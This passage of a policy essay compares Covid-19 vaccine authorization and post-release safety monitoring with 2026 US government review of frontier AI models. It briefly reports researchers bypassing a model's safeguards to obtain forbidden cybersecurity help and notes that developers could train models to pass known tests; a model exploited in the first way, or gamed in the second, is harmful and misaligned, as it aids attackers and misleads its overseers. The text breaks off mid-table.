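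The evidence from 2020 best supports the second requirement. Basic technical checks would have exposed many of the bad imaging models, and the FDA learned more about antibody tests from the NCI's panel of 110 blood samples than from hundreds of company notifications.

The claim about trust is weaker. Cities and governments bulk-bought antibody tests that nobody independent had checked, so a lack of oversight did not hold back demand. A review that finds a serious fault should slow a product down, so the promise that ethics adds no delay can at most be true of good products. In February 2020, even a short delay to a working virus test did harm.

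A fast process can also give false reassurance. The antibody policy of 16 March set sensible conditions, including validation and honest labelling, but relied on companies to meet them. An ethics review that consisted mainly of meetings and documents could fail in the same way. An ethics review would also need people, data and equipment that are hard to assemble during a crisis, which is why Shuren and Stenzel wanted the government to set up its testing capacity before the next outbreak.

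Perhaps the best example in the proposal's favour is QCovid, one of the few models that Wynants and colleagues found both sound and adequately accurate. Researchers at Oxford and elsewhere built it from the health records of about six million adults in England, checked it on another two million, and published it in October 2020. Government statisticians then tested it independently. The work was careful and very fast, but the winter wave had already peaked by February 2021, when the health service used the model to add up to 1.7 million people to the list of those it advised to stay at home.

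## Benefits and harms of the vaccines after release

When they were released, the Covid-19 vaccines had much better evidence behind them than the prediction models hospitals were using at the time. Pfizer and Moderna had each run a large Phase 3 trial. According to *From Bench to the Clinic*, Pfizer's trial ran at 152 sites and counted only illnesses that began at least seven days after the second dose. The Pfizer figures below come mainly from *RNA-Based COVID-19 vaccine candidates with clinical phase trials in progress*, and the Moderna figures from *COVID-19 vaccines for patients with cancer*.

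| | Pfizer | Moderna |
|---|---|---|
| Volunteers randomized | 43,548 | 30,420 |
| People who received the vaccine | 21,720 | 15,181 |
| Schedule | Two doses, 21 days apart | Two doses, 28 days apart |
| Cases of Covid-19, vaccine group | 8 | 11 |
| Cases of Covid-19, placebo group | 162 | 185 |
| Efficacy | 95% | 94.1% |
| Severe cases, vaccine against placebo | 1 against 9 | 0 against 30 |

The confidence interval for the efficacy of Pfizer's vaccine ran from 90.3 to 97.6 per cent, as *Practical handling of allergic reactions to COVID-19 vaccines* reports, and Moderna's from 89.3 to 96.8 per cent. Both lower bounds were far above the 30 per cent that the FDA had asked for. Moderna's vaccine was somewhat less effective in people over 65, at 86.4 per cent, according to *nSARS-CoV-2 and COVID-19 Pandemic*.

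Efficacy is a relative measure, and the absolute reduction in risk was smaller. *Review of Covid-19 vaccine clinical trials* reports that in Pfizer's trial, 162 of 17,511 people on placebo fell ill with Covid-19, compared with 8 of 17,411 who had the vaccine. Over roughly two months of follow-up, the vaccine therefore prevented about one case for every 114 people vaccinated. The trial was too small to show whether the vaccine prevented deaths. Two people in the vaccine group and four in the placebo group died, and the investigators attributed none of those deaths to the injections.

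Short-lived side effects were common. In the Moderna trial, 21.6 per cent of vaccinated people had a severe reaction such as exhaustion or a bad headache, compared with 4.4 per cent of those on placebo. More than four-fifths of the placebo group, 12,649 people, had taken the vaccine by the end of the trial's next phase, according to *Long-term safety and effectiveness of mRNA-1273 vaccine in adults*.

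### Harms too rare for a trial to find

A trial can miss a serious harm because too few people took part. If investigators see no cases of a harm among *n* vaccinated people, they can be 95 per cent confident only that its true rate is below about 3/*n*, a limit known as the rule of three.

A trial that vaccinates 20,000 people can rule out only harms more common than about 1 in 6,700, so a harm that affects 1 person in 10,000 could easily go undetected. Trials in children were much smaller. Pfizer's trial at ages 5 to 11 gave the vaccine to 1,518 children, according to *Effectiveness of the BNT162b2 vaccine in preventing morbidity and mortality*, so it could rule out only harms more common than about 1 in 500.

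The limit also applies separately to each group. To learn how a vaccine affects young men, researchers can count only the young men in the trial. If young men made up a tenth of the 20,000, the limit for them would be about 1 in 670.

A harm that also occurs without the vaccine is even harder to detect. In the Moderna trial, three vaccinated people and one on placebo developed Bell's palsy, a usually temporary weakness of the face. The trial could not show whether the vaccine raised the risk, because even if it had no effect, at least three of four such cases would fall in the vaccine group 31 per cent of the time.

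### How the government looked for harms

After release, American officials relied on several surveillance systems with different weaknesses. The Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS), run jointly by the CDC and the FDA, accepts reports of illness after vaccination from anyone. It covers the whole country and works quickly, but the reports arrive unchecked and there is no comparison group. If 200 million people each received one dose, and 1 per cent of them would die in an ordinary year, about 38,000 would die within a week of the injection even if the vaccine were harmless. FactCheck.org's *Unpacking the FDA's Black Friday Vaccine Memo* explains that safety investigations therefore typically begin in VAERS and continue elsewhere.

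The Vaccine Safety Datalink is one of the systems that continue to monitor vaccines for harms after release. It uses the medical records of more than ten million patients of large American health organizations. For Covid-19, its analysts compared people vaccinated in the previous three weeks with similar people vaccinated three to six weeks earlier. If a vaccine causes a harm soon after injection, the first group should have more of it. Everyone in the comparison chose to be vaccinated, which removes much of the bias of comparing vaccinated people with people who refused. But the method works poorly for harms that develop slowly.

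The CDC also set up v-safe, which texted volunteers to ask how they felt, daily at first and then less often. It was best at measuring common reactions. It also covered pregnant people, whom the trials had left out. By the end of February 2021, more than 35,000 participants had reported being pregnant, and researchers saw no obvious safety problem among them.

The first unexpected harm appeared on the opening day of Britain's vaccination campaign, when two health workers with histories of severe allergy had anaphylaxis, a dangerous allergic reaction. The Pfizer trial had excluded people who had reacted badly to earlier vaccines. In the first weeks of American use, the CDC counted about 11 cases per million first doses. Clinics could treat the reaction on the spot, so they observed people for at least 15 minutes after vaccination.

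### Blood clots after the Johnson & Johnson vaccine

On 13 April 2021 the CDC and the FDA recommended pausing use of the Johnson & Johnson (Janssen) vaccine, of which Americans had received about 6.8 million doses. VAERS had received reports of six women aged 18 to 48, one of whom had died, who developed clots in the veins that drain the brain and a shortage of platelets, the cell fragments that help blood to clot.

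The agencies recommended a pause after only six cases in nearly seven million doses because doctors very rarely see those two conditions together, and European regulators had just linked the same combination to AstraZeneca's vaccine, which uses similar technology. The agencies also had to warn doctors quickly that heparin, a standard treatment for clots, could make these patients worse.

The pause in Janssen vaccinations lasted ten days. By its end, the CDC had confirmed 15 cases, all in women. The rate was about seven per million doses for women aged 18 to 49 and one per million for older women. The agencies let vaccination resume with a warning. In December 2021 the CDC advised people to choose an mRNA vaccine instead, and in May 2022 the FDA restricted the Janssen vaccine to adults who could not or would not take another. By then the FDA had confirmed 60 cases, or just over three per million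 doses, and nine of them were fatal.

Janssen's own trial had included a case in October 2020, when a 25-year-old man in the vaccine group developed a clot in the brain. The company paused the trial for nearly two weeks, then resumed it after finding no clear evidence that the vaccine had caused the clot. That conclusion was defensible, given a single case among some 22,000 vaccinated people. At a rate of three cases per million, a trial would need nearly a million vaccinated people to have a 95 per cent chance of including at least one case.

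VAERS detected this harm partly because it was distinctive. If the vaccine had caused one extra heart attack for every 300,000 older people, the reports would probably have gone unnoticed among the thousands of heart attacks that happen anyway.

### Myocarditis after the mRNA vaccines

Myocarditis is inflammation of the heart muscle. Israeli officials noticed it in young men after the Pfizer vaccine in early 2021. Matthew Oster and colleagues, writing in *JAMA* in January 2022, later checked the American reports and calculated how many people developed it within a week of a second Pfizer dose:

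| Age | Male, cases per million doses | Female, cases per million doses |
|---|---|---|
| 12–15 | 71 | 6 |
| 16–17 | 106 | 11 |
| 18–24 | 52 | 4 |

These rates are probably too low, since VAERS misses some cases. In an internal memo, Vinay Prasad, who ran the FDA's vaccine centre in 2025, put the risk in the worst-affected groups at about 200 to 330 per million doses (Prasad, 2025, *Deaths in children due to COVID-19 vaccines and CBER's path forward*). He gave no source for this range, but studies of medical records have also found higher rates than VAERS did.

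Most people who developed myocarditis after vaccination recovered. A CDC study followed about 500 patients aged 12 to 29 and found that 83 per cent had fully or probably recovered after three months, and more than 90 per cent after at least a year, according to FactCheck.org. *Manufacturing a scandal*, an opinion article by the physician Jake Scott published by CIDRAP, an infectious-disease centre at the University of Minnesota, summarises studies of severe outcomes. In a French group of 558 patients with myocarditis after vaccination, nobody died in hospital and 0.2 per cent died over the next 18 months, compared with 1.3 per cent of patients with myocarditis after Covid-19. An American study of 333 young patients recorded no cardiac deaths, but 60 per cent of those with follow-up scans still showed signs of possible scarring, and nobody yet knows what that means for them in later life.

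Deaths do occur. A Korean study identified 21 deaths from vaccine-related myocarditis among 44 million vaccinated people, or about one in two million.

Officials often defended the vaccines by saying that infection causes more myocarditis than vaccination does. PolitiFact cites a 2022 study that put the risk seven times higher after infection. Prasad objects that such studies count only infected people who sought medical care, who are sicker than the rest, and that they combine age groups with very different risks. An analysis of English records by Martina Patone and colleagues supports his point about age groups. They estimated that a second Moderna dose caused 97 extra cases of myocarditis per million men under 40, compared with 16 per million after a positive Covid-19 test. For most other groups, they found a higher risk of myocarditis after infection.

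Prasad also accuses the FDA of waiting to acknowledge the risk until it had extended Pfizer's authorization to ages 12 to 15. The extension came on 10 May 2021 and the warning on 25 June. The dates fit his account, but the FDA may also have needed those six weeks to confirm a signal. Anna Durbin, a vaccine researcher at Johns Hopkins, told FactCheck.org that Israel's universal health system made the problem much easier to spot there.

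His complaint about what followed is stronger. A longer gap between doses seemed to lower the risk of myocarditis, and in 2021 several countries lengthened the gap or steered young men away from Moderna's vaccine. The CDC did not suggest an eight-week gap until February 2022, after most of the young Americans who wanted two doses had already had them.

### Fading protection, and who benefited

Protection against infection faded. In Pfizer's trial, efficacy fell from 96 per cent in the first two months after the second dose to 84 per cent after four to six months. The vaccine worked less well against the later Omicron variant. English researchers estimated that two Pfizer doses reduced symptomatic illness from Omicron by about 66 per cent within the first month and by only about 9 per cent after six months. A third dose temporarily restored much of the protection. Protection against severe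 illness lasted considerably longer.

The benefit also varied greatly with age, because the danger of the disease did. *Efficacy of Messenger RNA–1273 Against Severe Acute Respiratory Syndrome Coronavirus 2 Acquisition* describes a 2021 trial that compared immediate vaccination with standard care in young adults. Estimated efficacy against symptomatic illness was 71 per cent, but the interval was wide enough to include no effect. None of the symptomatic cases led to an emergency-room visit or a definite hospital admission. The trial was too small to detect a slight reduction in severe disease, but it suggests that severe disease was rare in this age group.

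John Ioannidis and colleagues estimated in *JAMA Health Forum* in 2025 that people over 60 accounted for about 90 per cent of the lives the vaccines saved worldwide, and people under 20 for 0.01 per cent. Myocarditis had nearly the opposite age pattern, so the balance of benefit and harm for an 80-year-old is a poor guide to the balance for a healthy boy of 16.

### How many lives the vaccines saved

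Published estimates of how many deaths the vaccines prevented differ widely. Oliver Watson and colleagues estimated in *The Lancet Infectious Diseases* in 2022 that vaccination prevented 14.4 million deaths in its first year. Their estimate rose to 19.8 million when they used excess deaths (deaths above the number predicted from earlier years), which include Covid-19 deaths that governments never recorded. Ioannidis and colleagues estimated that vaccination prevented about 2.5 million deaths over the whole period to October 2024, with a plausible range of 1.4 to 4 million.

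Watson and colleagues fitted a model of the epidemic to the deaths in each of 185 countries, then ran it again without vaccines. Without them, hospitals filled up and the virus reached many more people, including some whom vaccination would have protected indirectly by slowing its spread. Ioannidis and colleagues used a simpler method, multiplying the number of vaccinated people in each age group by the share likely to catch the virus, the chance that an infection would kill, and the vaccine's effectiveness against death. They left out indirect protection and assumed a lower risk of death from infection than Watson and colleagues did.

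Estimates of lives saved by the vaccines multiply several factors, so modest disagreements about each factor produce a large disagreement about the total. Among a million vaccinated people over 70, the vaccine saves 7,500 lives if half would otherwise catch the virus, 2 per cent of infections kill and the vaccine prevents 75 per cent of deaths. If the three figures are 80, 4 and 90 per cent, it saves 28,800.

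The higher estimates are probably too high, because people facing a much worse epidemic would have stayed at home more, which the model does not account for. The lower estimate, 2.5 million, is probably too low, since slower spread in 2021 must have saved some people, but it is still a very large benefit. All these estimates compare the vaccines with having none, so they do not measure the benefit of authorizing them months earlier. Ioannidis and colleagues attribute 57 per cent of the lives saved to the Omicron period, which began almost a year after the first EUA, and a delay of a few months would have lost fewer of those lives.

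### The dispute over deaths

In the memo of 28 November 2025, Prasad told his staff that at least ten children had died "after and because of" Covid-19 vaccination. He based this on an initial FDA review of 96 deaths reported to VAERS between 2021 and 2024, and gave no details of individual cases. He thought the true number was higher because many deaths go unreported, and suggested that American vaccine regulation "may have harmed more children than we saved".

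The finished review, dated 5 December, became public in May 2026 when Senator Ron Johnson, a Wisconsin Republican who is investigating vaccine safety, released it. In November 2026 Johnson released another FDA memo, on 88 deaths at ages 18 to 24. The reviewers graded each death by how likely it was that the vaccine had caused it. The figures for children are as CIDRAP gives them, and those for young adults come from MeteoWeb's *Nuovi documenti interni della FDA sui decessi successivi ai vaccini anti-Covid* (2026):

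| Link to the vaccine | Children | Ages 18–24 |
|---|---|---|
| Certain | 0 | 0 |
| Probable | 2 | 0 |
| Possible | 5 | 3 |
| Unlikely | 62 | 54 |
| Impossible to assess | 27 | 31 |

"Probable" means another cause is unlikely but reviewers cannot rule it out, and "possible" means another cause could also explain the death. BioSpace's *FDA's own report shows no child deaths definitively caused by COVID vaccination* counts seven possible deaths in children in addition to the two probable ones, but seven seems to be the total of probable and possible deaths.

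Inside Medicine's *Scoop* called Prasad's claim false and put the FDA's own range at zero to seven. That is a little unfair about the number, because FDA staff had sent Prasad a table of ten probable or possible cases six days before his memo. The table is in the released records quoted by Hart's *Two Girls Dropped From FDA's Death Count*, which was written for a partisan newsletter. The staff then removed three of the ten cases. They reclassified one, a 15-year-old boy who had drowned, as "unlikely" because he seemed to have an inherited heart condition. They decided they could not assess the deaths of two girls with myocarditis. One girl had traces of a common childhood virus in her heart, and the other had died more than five weeks after her dose, with no autopsy report available.

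Prasad's count of ten deaths was provisional, and most of the causality grades did not support his claim that the deaths were "because of" vaccination. Susan Ellenberg, who oversaw VAERS at the FDA from 1993 to 2004, told FactCheck.org that nobody can prove a vaccine did not contribute to a death, so the count depends heavily on what reviewers mean by "possible".

The staff did take the deaths seriously. They recommended adding "myocarditis with fatal outcomes" to the labels of the mRNA vaccines, according to *Chairman Johnson Questions CDC Awarding Pfizer $1.24 Billion for mRNA COVID-19 Vaccines* (2026), from Sen. Ron Johnson's office. Scott, one of Prasad's sharpest critics, agrees with that change. Prasad wanted a boxed warning, which is more prominent. Hart reports that discussion of any new label had stalled by mid-December, and FDA commissioner Marty Makary said publicly that the agency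 had no plans for a boxed warning.

The three young adults were women aged 19, 20 and 21 who fell ill about two weeks after a second dose. Johnson's press release, reproduced in *Chairman Johnson Releases Internal FDA Memo on COVID-19 Vaccine Deaths* (Raflik, 2026), states that all three developed myocarditis. *FDA: 3 young women may have died from COVID-19 vaccines* (Stieber, 2026) reports that the youngest had only possible signs of myocarditis and died of organ failure after heart failure. It also reports that reviewers thought a viral infection or something else might explain the deaths.

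Prasad is probably right that VAERS misses many deaths. If 15 million Americans aged 18 to 24 were vaccinated, and one in 1,000 people that age dies each year, more than 1,100 would die within four weeks of a dose by coincidence. The FDA memo covered only 88 reports. Most of the missing deaths would be road accidents, overdoses and suicides, which few doctors would think to report. Missing deaths from heart inflammation matter more, but we can't tell from a count of reports how many there were.

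Other evidence limits how large the problem could be but doesn't rule it out. A CDC study of young people in Oregon examined 40 deaths among people who had received an mRNA vaccine. Three died within 100 days of a dose, two from chronic illnesses and one from an undetermined natural cause, according to ASCP's *No Evidence mRNA COVID-19 Vaccines Tied To Fatal Cardiac Arrest* (2024). The study was far too small to detect a risk of one in a million.

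Little evidence supports Prasad's broader suggestion that the vaccines may have killed more children than they saved. His critics cite the roughly 2,000 American children who died of Covid-19. He answers that this is the wrong comparison because it does not show how many of them a vaccine would have saved. He is right, but his own suggestion also depends on that unknown number. Twelve former FDA commissioners replied in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that substantial evidence shows vaccination can reduce severe disease in many children, but they accepted that scientists could reasonably debate what to recommend for those at low risk.

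Prasad's conclusions about future vaccines also alarmed the commissioners. In the full memo, available in BioCentury's *FDA's Vinay Prasad, in his own words* (2025), he announced that the FDA would require randomized trials measuring actual illness for most new vaccines and would stop accepting antibody levels as grounds for extending a vaccine to new groups. The commissioners warned that this would delay better-matched vaccines in an outbreak. Prasad left the agency in the spring of 2026.

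Even if the vaccines caused all ten deaths that the two reviews graded probable or possible, and many more went unreported, the total would be very small compared with the lowest estimate of lives saved. Families of healthy teenage boys could still reasonably object that most of the people saved were much older. The review of adults is also unfinished. Hart quotes Prasad as writing in December 2025 that about 600 reported deaths at ages 18 to 40 had never been investigated, and the FDA has not published results for people over 24.

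### Two earlier hurried programmes

In February 1976, a soldier at Fort Dix, New Jersey, died of a swine flu virus similar to the one that caused the 1918 pandemic. In March, President Gerald Ford announced that the government would vaccinate the whole country. Insurers refused to cover the manufacturers, so Congress made the government liable instead, and vaccinations began on 1 October.

Within two weeks, three elderly people died after visiting the same clinic in Pittsburgh. Several states suspended vaccination, though investigators found no link between the deaths and the vaccine. Doctors later reported cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome. The government stopped the programme on 16 December, after about 45 million people had received the vaccine. Researchers later estimated that there was about one extra case of the syndrome for every 100,000 people vaccinated.

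Guillain-Barré syndrome after the 1976 swine flu vaccine was rarer than myocarditis in teenage boys after Covid vaccination, but people remember the 1976 programme as a fiasco because the pandemic never came. The virus had not spread beyond Fort Dix, so even a very small risk outweighed the benefit. Officials could have made the vaccine and waited for signs of an outbreak before injecting anyone, as some critics proposed at the time.

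Pandemrix was a vaccine made by the British company GSK for the 2009 influenza pandemic. The European Union had licensed a prototype against a different strain before the pandemic, so GSK only had to change the strain. About 30 million Europeans received it. In August 2010, doctors in Sweden and Finland reported unusually many cases of narcolepsy, a lifelong disorder that makes people fall asleep suddenly during the day, in vaccinated children. Finnish researchers found it about 13 times as common in vaccinated children and teenagers as in unvaccinated ones, or roughly one extra case for every 12,000 vaccinated.

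Scientists still disagree about the mechanism. They first suspected the vaccine's adjuvant, the ingredient that strengthens the immune response. But a Canadian vaccine with the same adjuvant had a much weaker association with narcolepsy, so something else probably contributed, perhaps the way GSK prepared the viral protein or infection with the virus. Most of the affected children carried a particular variant of an immune gene.

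### What a longer review would have found

Another four months of follow-up before release would have revealed that protection against infection was fading. It would have found little about the rare harms. By the rule of three, the number of people a trial must vaccinate to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing even one case is three divided by the rate:

| Harm | Approximate rate | Vaccinated people needed | Usual onset |
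|---|---|---|---|
| Myocarditis, males aged 16–17, Pfizer | 1 in 9,400 | 28,000 boys of that age | Within a week |
| Narcolepsy, Finns aged 4–19, Pandemrix | 1 in 12,000 | 36,000 children and teenagers | Weeks to months |
| Guillain-Barré syndrome, 1976 vaccine | 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | Within six weeks |
| Clots with low platelets, Janssen | 1 in 310,000 | 930,000 | One to two weeks |

One case would seldom be enough to prove that a vaccine caused the harm, as the man in Janssen's trial shows, so a trial would need to be several times larger still. Most of these harms begin within the two months that the FDA asked companies to follow their volunteers. Narcolepsy is a partial exception because families and doctors often took months to recognize it, so a trial would have needed longer follow-up as well as more children to detect it.

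A much larger trial could have found myocarditis by enrolling 28,000 boys aged 16 and 17 to receive the vaccine and another 28,000 to receive a placebo. It would have been slow and expensive, and investigators would have had to suspect in advance that boys of that age were at risk. No realistic trial would have found the blood clots.

By waiting, the FDA could also have learned from other countries' experience. It authorized Janssen's vaccine on 27 February 2021, and by early April European regulators had linked blood clots to AstraZeneca's similar vaccine. If the FDA had taken six more weeks, it would have known to look for clots. A country can gain from such a delay only if another country vaccinates its people first.

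The order in which a country vaccinates people also affects which harms it detects early. Most governments sensibly began with the elderly, who had the most to gain. Few teenage boys had therefore received an mRNA vaccine before the spring of 2021, so surveillance had little chance of detecting harms in that group. By the time the FDA added its myocarditis warning in June, millions of American teenagers had received a dose.

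## Government review of AI models today, and the legal ways around it

American law forbids the sale of an unlicensed vaccine, and an EUA is an exception to that rule. No such rule exists for AI models, so a developer can release one without federal approval. The government relies instead on a voluntary arrangement that gives it up to 30 days with the models it considers most dangerous. A president could easily shorten that period in a crisis, but it is already short. Binding rules exist for some uses of AI, mainly in the European Union and inside American federal agencies, and most of them have exceptions.

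### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed the order on 2 June 2026. By then the newest models could find flaws in software and combine several of them into one attack. The order's text, in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), sets out this sequence:

1. Security agencies develop classified tests of how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks, and choose a threshold.
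2. A developer can ask whether a model it is working on meets the threshold. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the main American electronic intelligence agency, decides after consulting other officials. A model that passes the threshold is a "covered frontier model".
3. The developer can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners".
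4. The developer and the government choose those partners together, partly so that companies running critical infrastructure can strengthen their defences early.

The developer then decides when to release the model to the public. Engadget's *Trump signs scaled-back AI cybersecurity order* describes the 30 days as coming before public release, but in the order they come before release to partners. If the government received a model on 1 September and the partners received it on 1 October, the public might wait until November. The order allows "up to" 30 days and sets no minimum, so a developer could offer the government only five.

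Under the order, nothing in this scheme authorizes a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. Officials therefore cannot use the order to create a licence, but it also leaves each agency's existing legal powers intact, and the Commerce Department used one of those powers ten days later.

The tests also cover only cyberattacks. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was poor at hacking would not be a covered model. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) adds that major developers might decline to take part, the criteria might be too narrow, or the review might be too short to find the risks. The order provided no new money.

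### From 90 days to 30

A draft executive order that circulated in May would have let the government study new models for 90 days before their public release, again only if the developers agreed. Trump was due to sign it on 21 May but postponed the signing a few hours beforehand. He told reporters that he "didn't like certain aspects of it" and that it could hurt American companies competing with China, according to CyberScoop's *Trump postpones executive order focused on AI security*. Engadget cites a report that people in the technology industry had pressed for the delay. Some of them reportedly wanted a review period of only 14 days.

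David Sacks, an investor who advised Trump on AI, was among those who lobbied against the earlier draft. According to CyberScoop's *Trump administration releases scaled-back AI executive order*, he called the cut to 30 days "a game changer" because companies could take part without delaying their releases. He also said the order should apply only to models with much greater cyber abilities than earlier ones.

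A former federal official who had seen the draft told CyberScoop that it was meant to make testing more thorough. In earlier tests, companies had done a lot of "hand holding", explaining to officials what a model was likely to do. The government now felt ready to test models without that help, which presumably takes longer. The draft would also have given security testers in finance and healthcare early access, so a longer window would have given them more time to fix weaknesses before attackers had the same tools.

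Neither CyberScoop nor Engadget reports an estimate from either side of how long a thorough test would take, so it is hard to say whether 30 days is enough. That must depend on the test, since a computer can run thousands of hacking exercises in a few days, but human experts may need weeks to find ways around a model's safeguards. Sacks has a reasonable point about participation, since a short review that every developer accepts might find more problems than a long one that most avoid. But he assumes the government can test a model while the company is still preparing its launch. If the company has to finish the model first, even 30 days could delay its release.

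### The June export controls

On 9 June Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, released Fable 5 to the public with safeguards against misuse. It gave a related model, Mythos 5, only to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure companies. Three days later the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to deny both models to all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. The company reportedly had as little as 90 minutes to comply, according to the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*. It could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone.

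The order relied on export controls, which restrict the supply of sensitive technology to foreigners. Sharing such technology with a foreigner inside the United States can count as an export, so the controls could apply to Anthropic's own staff. But the Atlantic Council's article argues that export controls were a poor fit. They target particular uses, such as weapons development, while this order withdrew a whole service from a class of people.

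The immediate cause was a report that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to perform forbidden cybersecurity tasks. The government disclosed no specific threat. Anthropic replied that other available models could already do the same things, and more than 100 cybersecurity leaders made that argument in an open letter. A White House official told Politico that the controls were "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us". Another told Axios that the model had to stay locked down until the government's own security systems were stronger, according to Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*. If so, the shutdown, like the early access for trusted partners, was meant to give defenders a head start.

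The government's motives are hard to judge because it was already fighting Anthropic in court. The company had refused to let the military use its models in fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. In February Trump told federal agencies to stop using its products, and the Defense Department labelled the company a risk to its supply chain. Harris and Cho report in *US Federal Government And Anthropic* that the courts split. In August a federal judge in California struck down one version of the label, partly because it violated Anthropic's right to free speech. In September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other, which lets the department keep Anthropic's products out of its systems.

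The Commerce Department lifted the export controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 the next day. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that the company had agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and coordinate with the government on future models. Anthropic also had to limit Mythos 5 to approved American organizations. The two sides negotiated these terms in private, so other companies could not tell what would satisfy the government.

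OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, was next. Its new model, GPT-5.6, was waiting for government approval at the end of June, according to *The US now has a de facto model licensing system* (Lee, 2026). It then went first to a restricted group for two weeks. This must have felt like a licensing system to the companies, though the government had used legal compulsion only against Anthropic. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, has said that the administration would probably use export controls against another company that did not "cooperate", according to the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank.

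In June, the government used an emergency power to add scrutiny, whereas the FDA's emergency powers reduce it. The process had the same weakness as the March 2020 authorization of hydroxychloroquine, because in both cases officials acted quickly without a standard written for the product. As Transformer points out, the order was not based on a formal test or agreed threshold.

### The unpublished framework

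The administration finished the rules for the voluntary scheme by 3 August, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. On 4 August it presented them to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and other large companies at the White House, but did not publish them. They were still secret in mid-October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) discussed what remained unknown.

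Some of the framework's contents have leaked. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*, reports that it covers models that are closed-source, state of the art and a risk to national security. A person familiar with the briefing told her that "state of the art" and "a risk to national security" have no clear definition. Officials from several agencies carry out the review. While they do, the company must keep the model in a highly secure environment and limit its employees' access.

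The government also reportedly asked for models as close to launch as possible. Testing these rather than early versions makes the results more reliable but gives up most of the time that parallel testing could save.

The framework seems to leave out open-weight models, whose files anyone can download. This is strange, because the case for testing before release is stronger for them than for closed models. A company can switch off a closed model, as Anthropic did within hours, but nobody can recall files that thousands of people have copied. However, the leading open-weight models come from Chinese companies, which would be unlikely to volunteer for testing.

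Critics who usually disagree have both objected to the secrecy. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which wants stricter rules, said that the rulebook cannot work if only technology companies know what is in it. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, who wants lighter rules, called it a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime". *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that a coalition from left and right asked the White House in September to publish the framework, and that officials had largely left open-source developers out of the preview.

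Other critics focus on the procedure. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues that no outsider can catch mistakes, because the NSA's director both sets the threshold and decides which models meet it. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, asks when the 30 days begin, whether officials can extend them, and what happens if they run out before the government reaches a conclusion. She also asks how a developer could appeal and who chooses the trusted partners, which numbered about 100 by August.

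Keeping the test questions secret makes sense, because developers could otherwise train a model to pass them. De Mooy accepts this, but notes that export rules have long combined secret methods with public thresholds, such as the length of an encryption key. Keeping the time limits and the appeal process secret is harder to defend, because knowing them would not help a developer cheat. If the time limits are secret, the public might not find out that the government had cut the review to three days in an emergency.

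### The testing centre

The NSA runs the classified tests, but the government's main public testing body is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), a small centre in the Commerce Department that was until recently called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Its agreements with developers let it test their models before and after release, but it has no power to restrict a model. The June order gave its parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, only a consulting role.

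CAISI has a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart receives, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026). The government hired a director for the centre in April and fired him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of the centre's parent agency is now acting director.

De Mooy writes that shortly after Trump signed the June order, the administration reportedly told the centre to stop publishing its assessments of models. In August, members of Congress began asking why.

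The centre has also moved closer to the White House. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report in The Information that three senior officials would transfer there and answer to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. Six months earlier, Lutnick had reportedly invited both men to help manage the centre. In November, two former officials told the Associated Press that CAISI staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office.

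Some critics worry that the White House could soften or suppress CAISI's findings to please the industry. Others argue that access to the president could bring the centre more influence and money, which it needs. Both could happen. If the White House pressured the centre, outsiders would have much less information than they had in the FDA's vaccine dispute, because the centre no longer publishes its assessments.

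### The accord and the task force

On 29 September, Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as voluntary. Each company promised four layers of control: technical monitoring of its models, an internal team to check that the monitoring works, an external auditor, and an independent board committee to oversee the rest.

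The accord does not provide for a government-appointed auditor or a common testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. Publicly traded companies also hire their own financial auditors, but the law requires those audits, and the auditors follow shared standards. An AI company that disliked its evaluator's conclusions could limit the evaluator's access or replace it.

Administration officials met the companies again on 3 December to set dates, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The companies agreed to hire their auditors by 31 December and set minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027. They will "aim" to have their board committees meet by the end of January. The auditors are meant to monitor safety continuously, so they may matter more after release than before it.

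Trump also created a Super Intelligence Force, which does not test models. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, chairs it, and Michael is one of three vice chairs. It has 120 days to report on AI risks, standards for advanced models and the possible harm from excessive regulation, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*. Under its reported charter, it will also consider whether developers should be legally required to tell the government about security breaches. The Justice Department set up its own task force in November, mainly to deal with foreign governments and criminals who tamper with American AI, according to Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026).

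The arrangements could change again soon. Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced a bill on 10 November that would make NSA reviews compulsory, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won majorities in both houses of Congress that month and that several have promised to investigate AI companies.

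### Exceptions already in the law

A government that wants to use an AI system quickly can rely on several formal exceptions. These apply to particular uses of AI, so none is equivalent to an EUA for releasing a frontier model.

| Exception | Who decides | Ground | How long | Check on the decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
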